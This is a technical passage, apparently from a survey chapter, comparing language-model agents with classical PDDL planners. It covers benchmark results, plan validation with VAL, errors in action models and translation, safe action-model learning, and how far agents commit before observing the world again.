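Reasoning models narrowed the gap with classical planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on the PDDL files for 93 tasks from past planning competitions. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best, each solving 63.4% of the tasks. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all but two. Only 73.4% of the steps in o1's plans were executable, the highest share of any language model. In some cases o1 wrongly concluded that a task had no solution. The tasks had been public for years, so the models may have remembered some of the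 answers.

Corrêa and colleagues removed that last problem by generating new tasks. They created 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The tasks were much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a common benchmark, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new set had tasks with up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

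Each language model received the domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA, a standard planner, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
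|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest model in the study and is no longer among the strongest, so these figures probably understate what language models could do by late 2026.

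The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles have to share out their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Every planner solved all 45 tasks in the elevator domain, Miconic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Some of the language models' plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

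Random names do not completely rule out memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

The language models needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics processor memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes out its thinking) on one task. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

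### Which reasons for the pipeline remain

In 2023, the usual argument for handing the problem to a planner was that language models couldn't plan. That argument is now much weaker for tasks like these, but planners still have three advantages: they use little compute, some guarantee a shortest plan, and a completed search can prove a task impossible. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest.

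Language models may still be weak at judging what is possible at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action was applicable and what state it would produce. They were only slightly better at judging whether a state could be reached, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. The largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models may not share this weakness.

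A validator is useful even when the language model is good at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any planner, but it failed on 115 of the 360. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, whereas a language model can return a long, well-formatted plan with an illegal step in the middle. An agent executing that plan would discover the error only on reaching that step, but VAL can find it beforehand with a single pass through the plan.

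A better generator also makes the validator more useful. The loop is still sound, and it comes closer to being complete because more of the proposals are valid. A designer can also have both a planner and a language model attempt the task, and the validator can accept whichever plan is valid. Taking the best result in each domain, from Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of the three planners, gives 282 solved tasks, 37 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

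The language models in these tests received correct PDDL domain and problem files, just as the planners did. To move a real database, an agent would first need a person or another model to write these files. VAL would then check the agent's plan against them even if they contained errors like the 56 factual ones that people had to find in GPT-4's work.

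## What a validated plan guarantees, and what it does not

A valid plan can still be incorrect, as the truncated copy showed. VAL checks only that a plan reaches the goal in the model, whereas a correct plan gives the user what they wanted when it is carried out in the world.

A plan can also be correct without being valid. Suppose the model wrongly requires server B to be empty before a copy, and B already holds another small database. VAL would then reject the plan "copy, delete", although the plan might work.

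To get from a valid plan to a correct one, the argument for verifying first needs five premises:

1. The action model is faithful. Whenever it allows an action, the world allows it too, and the action has the predicted effects.
2. The initial state in the model matches the world.
3. The formal goal matches what the user meant.
4. Nothing relevant changes before or during execution, apart from what the agent does.
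5. The agent executes the plan that passed the check.

If all five hold, the plan must work. The model and the world start in the same state. Whenever their states match before a step, that step is possible in the world because it is possible in the model, and it leads to the same next state in both. Their states therefore still match after the last step, when the goal has been reached in the model, so it has been reached in the world too.

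### Missing and superfluous preconditions

An action model can be too permissive or too strict. If it lacks a precondition, bad plans pass. In the database example, *delete* lacks the condition that the copy is intact, which a designer could add like this:

```
:precondition (and (on ?d ?from) (on ?d ?to)
                   (intact ?d ?to)
                   (not (= ?from ?to)))
```

VAL now rejects "copy, delete", but only if *copy* doesn't list `intact` as an effect. A designer who assumes that copying always works will list it there, and the bad plan will pass again. Making `intact` an effect of *check* is better, because the shortest valid plan then becomes "copy, check, delete". In the model, *check* then always finds an intact copy. This simplification does no harm as long as the agent stops when the comparison fails, because the data are still on A.

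If the model has an unnecessary precondition, such as the rule about an empty server, VAL rejects good plans, and a planner may even report that a possible task is impossible. The user loses time but no data, so for an action like *delete*, an unnecessary precondition is usually the less harmful mistake.

Language models seem to write preconditions less accurately than effects. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, had nine models from 2025 write about 100 PDDL domains from English descriptions, using three methods. After up to three rounds of correction, 87% to 93% of the domains parsed, depending on the method. The researchers scored each domain from 0 to 100 against a reference version, with lower scores for missing or superfluous items. The average was 57 to 64 for preconditions and 61 to 70 for effects. Domains that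 didn't parse, which apparently counted as zero, explain little of the shortfall. With one method, 99% of Claude Sonnet 4's domains parsed, but it still scored only 69 for preconditions and 76 for effects.

Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave its preconditions implicit. Someone who writes "delete removes the database from the server" may not think to add that the copy must be intact.

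### Learning preconditions from successful runs

Classical planning research offers a way to avoid missing preconditions without anyone having to think of them. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, learn the action model from records of earlier successful runs, for example by a human operator. Each record contains the full state before and after every action. The algorithm starts by treating every fact as a precondition and assuming that actions have no effects. It then applies two rules:

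- If a fact did not hold before some successful use of the action, it is not a precondition.
- If a fact changed during a successful use, that change is an effect.

Everything that held before every successful use remains a precondition, whether or not the action really needs it.

Suppose an operator has deleted three databases, and the records describe the situation before each one:

| | Delete 1 | Delete 2 | Delete 3 |
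|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the source server | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete copy on the other server | yes | yes | yes |
| Users connected to the source | no | no | yes |
| Night-time | yes | no | no |
| Fewer than a million rows | yes | yes | yes |

After the first delete, the learned model allows *delete* only in the exact circumstances of that delete. The second delete happened during the day, so the algorithm drops the condition that it must be night. The third happened while users were connected, so the algorithm also drops the condition that no users are connected. Three preconditions remain: the data are on the source, the other server has a complete copy, and the database has fewer than a million rows. Each delete only removed the data from the source, so that is the only effect in the model.

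The learned model does not allow *delete* after a truncated copy, although nobody wrote a rule about truncation. The drawback of the method is that the model also does not allow the agent to delete a database of two million rows, even when the copy is complete.

The same caution is more useful for *copy*. If every recorded copy involved fewer than a million rows, the algorithm keeps that condition for *copy* too, and the condition is necessary if the tool silently truncates anything larger. The algorithm keeps both the needless condition and the necessary one because it can't distinguish them from the records.

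Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if it meets this condition for every state *s* and action *a*: if the learned model allows *a* in *s*, the true model allows it too, and both lead to the same next state. This is the first of the five premises, and the proof that the algorithm achieves it has two parts:

- A true precondition held before every successful use, so the algorithm never removed it.
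- The algorithm can miss a true effect only if the fact already held before every recorded use. But then it kept that fact as a precondition, so the fact holds before the action and still holds afterwards.

Any plan that is valid in the learned model will therefore run in the world and reach the predicted state. This is a narrow kind of safety, because the algorithm keeps a safety rule only if every recorded run obeyed it. If the operator had once told the server to delete a database whose copy was incomplete, and the server had done so, the algorithm would have dropped the condition that the copy be complete.

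Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that the learned model allows every plan that can be proved safe from the records, so a better algorithm could not avoid the refusals. They also make the method more practical by learning one description of *delete* for all servers, whereas the original treats deleting from server A and deleting from server C as unrelated actions.

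They also calculate how many recorded runs are enough. Let ε be the acceptable share of solvable tasks for which the learned model yields no plan, and δ the acceptable chance that the records are too unrepresentative to achieve this. Then it is enough to have

*m* ≥ (1/ε) (2*N* ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

runs, where *N* counts the ways in which the predicates can apply to the actions' parameters. In the original database model, `on` can apply to either of two servers in each of two actions, so *N* = 4. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 236 runs, however many servers there are. It assumes that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. On unfamiliar tasks the learned model may refuse more often, but the plans it does allow are still safe.

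In practice the method may need far fewer runs. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve standard planning domains, and it recovered the exact action model from one run in eleven of them and from two runs in the other. The records of these runs were complete and free of errors, which is hard to achieve in a real system. The guarantee also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

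In the truncated copy example, if nobody records the number of rows, two copies that look identical in the records can turn out differently, and the guarantee no longer applies. If somebody does record it, the effect of *copy* depends on the size of the database. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the method to effects that depend on circumstances, and *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends it to numbers. Random errors in the records are harder to handle. Juba and colleagues expect that a model learned from such records could be safe only with high probability. If the actions also have random outcomes and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think learning a safe model is impossible.

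Language-model agents produce plenty of logs, but a log of tool calls contains only the tools' replies, such as "copy OK", not the full state.

An agent can also learn a model that accepts plans that may fail. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) contrasts safe models, which often reject valid plans, with optimistic models, which let an agent speculate about plans that might exist. An optimistic model suits an agent that can tolerate failure, especially since the learner can also use records of failed attempts.

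### The wrong starting point or the wrong goal

Even with a faithful action model, a validated plan can do harm if its initial state is wrong. Suppose an old inventory lists a copy of the database on server B, but somebody wiped B last week. The initial state then includes `(on db B)`, and in the original model "delete" is a valid plan on its own. Its preconditions hold and it reaches the goal in one step, but executing it destroys the only copy.

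Leaving out a fact usually does less damage. PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, so an omission tends to block actions and leave the planner without a plan. The exception is a precondition that requires something to be false. If *delete* requires that nobody is using A, and the problem file leaves out `(in-use A)`, VAL will treat A as idle.

Mistakes in the goal are harder to notice, because the planner will usually still find a plan. A user who wants to move a database probably also wants the website to keep running during the move. An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it cannot include that requirement.

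Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested extra user constraints by adding one sentence to standard planning tasks. In one Blocksworld task, the user wants to reverse a red block and a blue block, but requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow one immediately afterwards. The usual plan still reaches the goal but breaks this rule. The researchers checked every plan against a reference model that included the constraint. The added sentences roughly halved the success rates of four reasoning models, both when they planned directly and when they wrote a formal description for a solver.

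### How often a translation has the wrong meaning

The best-known figure for translation errors comes from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model is given a correct PDDL domain and an English description of a task and must write the problem file. The benchmark then tests whether that file means the same as a reference file, even if the two are written differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, and calls specification the bottleneck.

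That range is out of date for strong models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used Planetarium tasks to test a pipeline with repairs. After the language model wrote a problem file, the pipeline parsed it, compared it with the domain, ran a planner and had VAL check the plan. A second call to a language model then compared the file with the English description. If anything failed, the model could revise the file, up to twice. Each row below covers about 60 tasks:

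| Model | Worked example in the prompt | VAL accepted a plan | File had the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 100% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini did about as well as the early models. Without an example, it described the wrong task in at least 23 of 60 files, and VAL still accepted a plan for each of them. The two stronger models almost never did this. But the conditions were favourable, because the domains were familiar and correct, and the descriptions were already close to PDDL.

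The results were less clear for tasks with durations and quantities. Opus 4.7's files passed all the checks in 93% to 100% of cases but matched the reference exactly in only 22% to 25%. Many of the mismatches may be harmless. On Planetarium, where an equivalence test was available, the files GPT-5.5 wrote without an example had the right meaning in 93.2% of cases but matched exactly in only 81.4%. No such test existed for the harder tasks, so their true error rate is unknown. Some files left out or changed the quantity to minimise, such as total time, and a plan can be valid even if it minimises the wrong quantity.

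In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a weak translator, Llama 3.1-8B. They trained it on pairs of descriptions and problem files that a planner had verified, and used the planner's error messages to guide up to five rounds of revision. On 1,000 test tasks from 13 domains, the share of files that a planner could solve, among those that parsed, rose from 9.7% to 80.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from training, since the trained model reached 80.1% without the revisions.

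A solvable file can still describe the wrong task, but Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with plans for the reference files. Agreement rose from 10.9% to 81.2%, so the files probably became more faithful as well. This evidence is indirect, because two files can lead to the same plan but differ in facts the plan never uses.

In all these tests of problem files, the language model received a correct domain. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, removed that help. Their agent wrote both files from descriptions that named the actions but omitted their preconditions and effects. It could edit the files, run VAL and a planner, and ask a critic about the plan. The final test took place in a simulator that the agent never had access to. These are the results for 106 tasks from four domains:

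| Model | Tasks with a valid plan | Plans that worked in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 104 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 60 | 11 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded on 89.6% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% when it planned directly without PDDL. Nearly a third of Gemma's valid plans failed in the simulator, and so did most of Qwen's. A language model had to convert each plan into the simulator's format, which may have caused a few of these failures, since about 2% of known correct plans failed after conversion. Each model had only one run.

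In one of the domains, a robot arm sorts rings onto pegs. The models' PDDL often lacked the precondition that would stop the arm from taking a ring from underneath another on the same peg. The resulting plans were valid, but the simulator did not allow the move.

### Why VAL cannot detect a mistranslation

In every setting that Rosa and colleagues report, the share of tasks for which the planner found a plan equals the share for which VAL accepted one. This is to be expected, because both programs read the same files and neither reads the English description. If a file describes the wrong task, the planner solves that task, and VAL confirms that the plan solves it.

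Failure to find a plan is more informative. If the user's task is known to be possible, an unsolvable file must contain a mistake. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery task whose file leaves out the connection between two places, so the truck cannot move. But a model can make a file solvable without making it correct. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's revisions reduced the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

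Detecting a mistranslation requires information from outside the PDDL files. A separate simulator can provide it, but somebody has to build the simulator correctly, and it tests only particular plans. If the model omits the rule about stacked rings, a plan that happens to move only the top rings will still succeed, and the error will remain for the next task.

An equivalence test like Planetarium's compares the whole problem file with a correct one, and anyone who already has the correct file doesn't need the translation. The test is therefore useful for choosing a translator in advance, but it can't check the translation of a new task.

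People can review the files themselves, as they did when they found the 56 factual errors in GPT-4's action models. This is manageable for a domain that many tasks will share, but much less so if every task needs new PDDL. Reading the plan may be easier than reading the action model. The critic in PDDLCoder received the English description and the plan but not the PDDL, and when Laule and colleagues removed the critic, successes with DeepSeek fell from 95 to 73. But a language-model critic is not a dependable substitute for a person. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 files by hand, their critic's verdict matched theirs on only 13.

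The remaining option is to try the actions where failure does no harm, as in the rehearsal on duplicate servers, and compare the results with the model's predictions. Here the agent uses the same act-observe-revise loop to test the model.

### Executing a different plan from the one that passed

Even a correct model can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose *check* finds an intact copy on server B, and customers then place new orders on server A. *Delete* will destroy those orders. The classical model does not include customers, so VAL cannot detect this problem. The agent has to block new orders before copying, or repeat the check just before it deletes.

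The agent may also depart from the plan itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then work through the task in a ReAct loop, with the plan included in the prompt. A program counted the plan as followed if all its identifiable steps occurred in the right order, even with other actions in between. These are the ranges across the three models:

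| Benchmark | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household games) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. All these percentages are rough, because matching a written step to an action takes some judgement. Agreement between the program and two human reviewers was only modest, and the reviewers agreed with each other about as little.

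Departing from a plan is often sensible. An agent that expects a mug in a drawer and finds the drawer empty should look elsewhere. These plans were also informal text that no validator had approved. But if agents depart from validated plans in the same way, the validation no longer covers what they do. An agent could submit "copy, check, delete", receive approval, read "copy OK" and skip the check. It would then have executed "copy, delete", which VAL would have rejected. Adding actions can also break a validated plan, since one unplanned *delete* can invalidate everything after it. So even if these plans had been validated, the guarantee would not have covered some of the runs that counted as following them.

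One way to prevent the language model from skipping steps is to have ordinary software issue them. Oota and colleagues tried this with plans fixed in advance. With DeepSeek-V4, success rose from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld but fell from 47% to 37% on WebArena. They also report 92% on ALFWorld, but with a method that carries out several plans and selects the best run, which is not an option when the first run may wipe a server.

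On ALFWorld, agents also completed the whole fixed plan in only 54% to 73% of tasks before they ran out of steps. If an agent stops partway through a validated plan and the other premises hold, every step it took was legal, but it may not have reached the goal.

Enforcing a fixed plan makes most sense when the planner has the relevant facts in advance. On an unfamiliar website, the planner usually lacks them, so the agent needs some freedom to change course. The software can allow this and still check plans by validating each revised plan from the current state before the agent continues.

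## How far to commit before looking again

Even if software validates every revised plan, a designer has to decide how often the agent should stop and revise. An agent's commitment is the number of actions it settles on before it looks at the world again. The commitment is two if the agent runs "copy, delete" as a script, and one if it copies, compares the servers, and only then chooses its next action.

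How many steps an agent executes before looking again doesn't depend on what produces the plan. If a classical planner computes a fifty-step plan, the agent can execute only the first step, observe the new state, and have the planner replan from there. The harness can also run all fifty steps of a plan written by a language model before the model reads any results.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the difference down formally. Let *q* be the user's question, *a*ᵢ the *i*-th action and *o*ᵢ its result. An agent that plans one step at a time chooses *a*ₜ using

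*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁.

An agent that plans everything in advance chooses its actions using *q* alone. But if step *k* fails, it can replan using *q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ, which is everything a step-by-step agent would know at that point. The two agents differ only in when they use the results. Otani and colleagues call monitoring eager if the agent considers every result, and lazy if it considers results only after a trigger such as a failure.

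### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied this choice long before language models. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared the two in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation from *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990). In Tileworld, an agent earns points by moving tiles across a grid to fill holes. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, and they continue to do so while the agent thinks.

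Kinny and Georgeff found that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one kept reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agent tended to do better in a world that changed quickly, because it noticed when the hole it was heading for had disappeared or a better one had opened nearby.

The results of a later experiment only partly match the earlier ones. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored significantly higher than the least committed one at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. Its lead grew to a peak as the world sped up, then shrank, but it never fell behind. Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects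 of faster change. Time spent thinking does more harm, which favours commitment, but so does missing an opportunity, which favours reconsidering.

Both experiments suggest that commitment loses value once the world changes fast enough, but they differ on whether cautious agents ever do better. This may be because Pollack's strategy had an override that let a sufficiently important new option interrupt a plan. An agent with a good override gets some of the benefit of caution without constantly reconsidering its plans.

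A language-model agent faces a similar trade-off, since every extra look means another call to the model. Tileworld is a poorer guide to how much harm a mistake can do. Its agent loses some time if it walks to a vanished hole, but can go on to the next one, whereas a language-model agent that wipes the only copy of a database can't make up for it on the next task.

### Planning everything in advance

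Kinny and Georgeff's result favours the bold policy when only the agent changes its environment. Otani and colleagues tested this with 3,044 questions that required several lookups in a knowledge base or Wikipedia. They gave four language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the same tools under both policies. Agents that planned all their lookups in advance, and replanned only when a tool returned no valid result, were as accurate as step-by-step agents and used between a third and a half of the tokens. Otani and colleagues note that many earlier comparisons did not let the advance planner replan at all, which may be why planning ahead had looked so brittle.

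The result depends on what triggers a new plan. A lookup that finds nothing is easy to recognise as a failure, but a truncated copy that returns "copy OK" would not trigger one. The tools also only read data, so a wrong step did no harm beyond wasting tokens.

A changing world is one reason to commit to fewer steps, and the model's own misjudgement is another. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that long commitments are brittle even when the agent can observe everything, because language models misjudge the value of future steps and an early misjudgement carries through the whole sequence. Its method, FLARE, looks several steps ahead but commits only to the next action before planning again. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) questions whether any fixed number of steps is right for a robot. An arm moving predictably through empty space can commit for longer than one touching an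 object, and an irreversible action may justify a much earlier check.

An agent can also inspect too much. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a language model had to choose among 14 options and lost points for inspecting them. The original model found the best option, worth 93.29 points, early on, but it inspected all 14, which used 134 points and left it with a loss of 40.71. After further training, the model stopped after eight inspections, which used 27 points, and took the same option for a gain of 66.29. In another example, the original model bought stock before learning how the items' profits would develop, and later couldn't afford the best one. The trained model inspected all eight items first, so training evidently hadn't just made it inspect less.

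### Agents that can look but rarely do

The test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, introduced in the background section, measures how often agents choose to look. It has 50 tasks in five domains, and ten of the tasks are impossible. Three of the domains are standard in planning research, and the other two involve assigning web traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. The language models read each task in plain English, while a hidden PDDL model determines which actions are applicable and whether the goal has been reached.

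Four models tried every task under six prompting strategies offline and three agent designs online, which makes 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes. Online, an agent could make at least 20 calls, and up to three times the length of the shortest plan if that was more. An inapplicable action ended the episode. These are the success rates on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Best offline strategy | ReAct | Reflexion | ReAct with a critic |
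|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

Taking the best of six strategies slightly overstates the offline planners' performance. But even the simplest strategy, asking for the plan directly, did better than ReAct with all four models.

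The online agents had no excuse for this, as the proof mentioned earlier shows. It takes any offline planner and builds an online agent from it as follows:

1. The agent makes four sensing calls, which return an overview of the task, the objects, the available actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline planner's description.
2. It runs the offline planner internally. This uses no calls to the environment.
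3. It executes the planned actions in order and submits the result. If the planner has concluded that the task is impossible, the agent reports that instead.

The environment starts in the state that the offline planner assumed, and each action has one outcome. The actions in a valid plan can therefore be executed in order, and the last one reaches the goal. A plan of *n* steps takes *n* + 5 calls, so a two-step plan would use seven calls, and the limit is at least 20. Every successful offline plan in the experiment fitted within the limit.

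The shortfall must therefore come from the agent (the language model and the software that prompts it), not the environment. ReAct, for instance, prompts the model for one action at a time and never requires a complete plan.

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions came after a fresh look at the state. An average episode contained 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries, and in 58% of the episodes with any action, the agent never looked. The agents received a reply after every action, but it was a bare acknowledgement that contained almost no information about the state. The number of turns in a loop is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent commits before looking again.

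Looking too rarely is only part of the explanation, because the offline planners couldn't look at all and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is overconfidence. The agents chose actions before they had a complete plan, and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. The researchers compare them to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, although the bold agents did have a plan to follow.

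The online agents were also poor at recognising impossible tasks. Across both regimes, the systems identified such tasks in only 32 of 360 episodes. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. About nine in ten of the online agents' failures to recognise an impossible task ended with an inapplicable action.

Neither reflective memory nor a critic did better than ReAct with any model. The critic was a second call to the same language model, which saw the same history and couldn't query the state. It hardly changed the share of episodes that ended in an inapplicable action. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15.0% of episodes ran out, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

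Besides the age of the models and the harsh rule about inapplicable actions, these results have two other limits:

- Each combination of model and method had only one run per task. With 40 solvable tasks, the test could have missed even fairly large differences between the agent designs.
- Reflexion normally writes a lesson between attempts at a task. Here it had only one attempt, and wrote lessons only after badly formed calls, so the result says little about Reflexion where resets are possible.

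### Guessing the missing facts

The tasks in that test came with a complete description, so a perfect planner would never have needed to look. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left facts out of the description. In their main game, Coin Collector, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building, but it learns how the rooms connect only by moving around.

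Huang and colleagues compared a conservative policy with an aggressive one. A conservative agent relies only on facts from the description or its own observations. Those facts rarely cover the whole route to the coin, so it plans a short way, for instance into an unexplored room, and then plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and replans only when the environment rejects an action. Under each policy, the language model either wrote the plan directly or wrote PDDL from which a classical planner computed the plan. This gave four kinds of agent and showed that how far an agent commits and how its plan is produced can vary separately.

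Some aggressive agents also received hints, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the buildings. These are averages over 100 buildings and three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B):

| Agent | Solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Direct, aggressive | 99.3% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Direct, aggressive with hints | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
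| PDDL, conservative | 91.7% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| PDDL, aggressive | 91.3% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| PDDL, aggressive with hints | 89.7% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

How far agents committed before looking again made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved, but it changed how many calls they needed and how often they failed. Without hints, the aggressive direct agent averaged about half a call fewer per task than the conservative one but failed 2.8 times per task, while the conservative one almost never failed. With hints, the aggressive agent needed about 40% fewer calls. The trade-off became sharper on longer routes, where conservative agents needed more calls and aggressive ones failed more often.

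The 40% saving overstates the value of commitment, because only the aggressive agents received the hints and part of the saving comes from that extra information. A conservative agent that used the hints only to decide which door to try first might have saved calls without failing much more often. Huang and colleagues counted any use of a hint as commitment and left this case to later work.

A failed attempt also did little harm in this game, because the environment rejected an impossible move and left the agent where it was. But the aggressive agents often noticed a wrong guess late. In 20% of their planning rounds, a move took them to a different room from the one in the plan, and they carried on with the plan. Nearly all of these rounds later ended with a rejected move. A server may not reject the action that follows a wrong guess, as with the old inventory that listed a copy on B.

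Huang and colleagues also tried two hybrids. In the fixed version, the agent starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. For direct agents with hints, this reduced failed attempts from 1.5 to 1.1 per task and raised calls from 2.5 to 2.9. In the free version, the model chooses how to reason. With hints, it behaved almost exactly like an aggressive agent. Some PDDL hybrids failed more often than either pure policy.

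### An exception on ALFWorld

The researchers repeated the comparison in their own version of ALFWorld, with five rooms and 15 containers or surfaces per task. The tasks gave no explicit hints, but an agent could use common sense to guess where a household object might be. The direct agents behaved much as before. With Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the conservative and aggressive agents both solved every task, but the conservative agent averaged 0.14 failed attempts per task, compared with 2.67 for the aggressive one.

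The agents that wrote PDDL were the exception:

| PDDL agent | Solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, conservative | 63% | 11.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive | 75% | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, conservative | 30% | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive | 26% | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Here the conservative agents failed more often and needed two to three times as many calls. Huang and colleagues attribute the many failures to the difficulty of the domain, but their analysis of Coin Collector suggests a more specific cause. In that game, about 96% of the conservative PDDL agent's failures with DeepSeek-Flash came from a wrong location in the problem file, typically because the model had copied the agent's starting room instead of its current one. A conservative agent updates its PDDL after every short stretch, so it has more chances to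 make such mistakes, and looking more often helps only if it correctly records what it sees.

### The closed-world assumption

PDDL doesn't distinguish guesses from known facts, and it treats any unlisted fact as false, a rule called the closed-world assumption. At the start of Coin Collector, an agent that lists only known facts includes no connections between unexplored rooms, so the planner treats those rooms as unconnected and finds no route to the coin. The language model can avoid this by giving the planner a nearer goal, as the conservative agents did, or by listing guesses as facts, as the aggressive ones did.

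An ordinary PDDL file cannot mark a fact as unknown or 86% likely, so any hint the language model uses becomes a certainty in the file. Huang and colleagues found that the models put likely connections into their files much more often than unlikely ones, and conclude that they treat the hints nearly as facts. Including a likely connection is reasonable as a single best guess, but the risk grows with each guess in the plan. A route that relies on one connection that is 86% likely and another that is 84% likely exists in only about 72% of buildings, if the two are independent.

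Trusting a hint over an observation is less reasonable. With hints, Gemini 3 Flash's PDDL agents made 0.79 moves per task that contradicted known facts, compared with 0.47 without them. The model sometimes listed a likely connection after observing that the connection was missing. All the hints in this study were accurate averages for the test buildings, so the study doesn't show how much damage a misleading hint would do.

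Classical planning has several ways to plan without assuming that everything unknown is false:

- Conformant planning looks for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every initial state the agent considers possible, without any sensing.
- Contingent planning produces a plan with branches, and the results of sensing actions determine which branch the agent follows.
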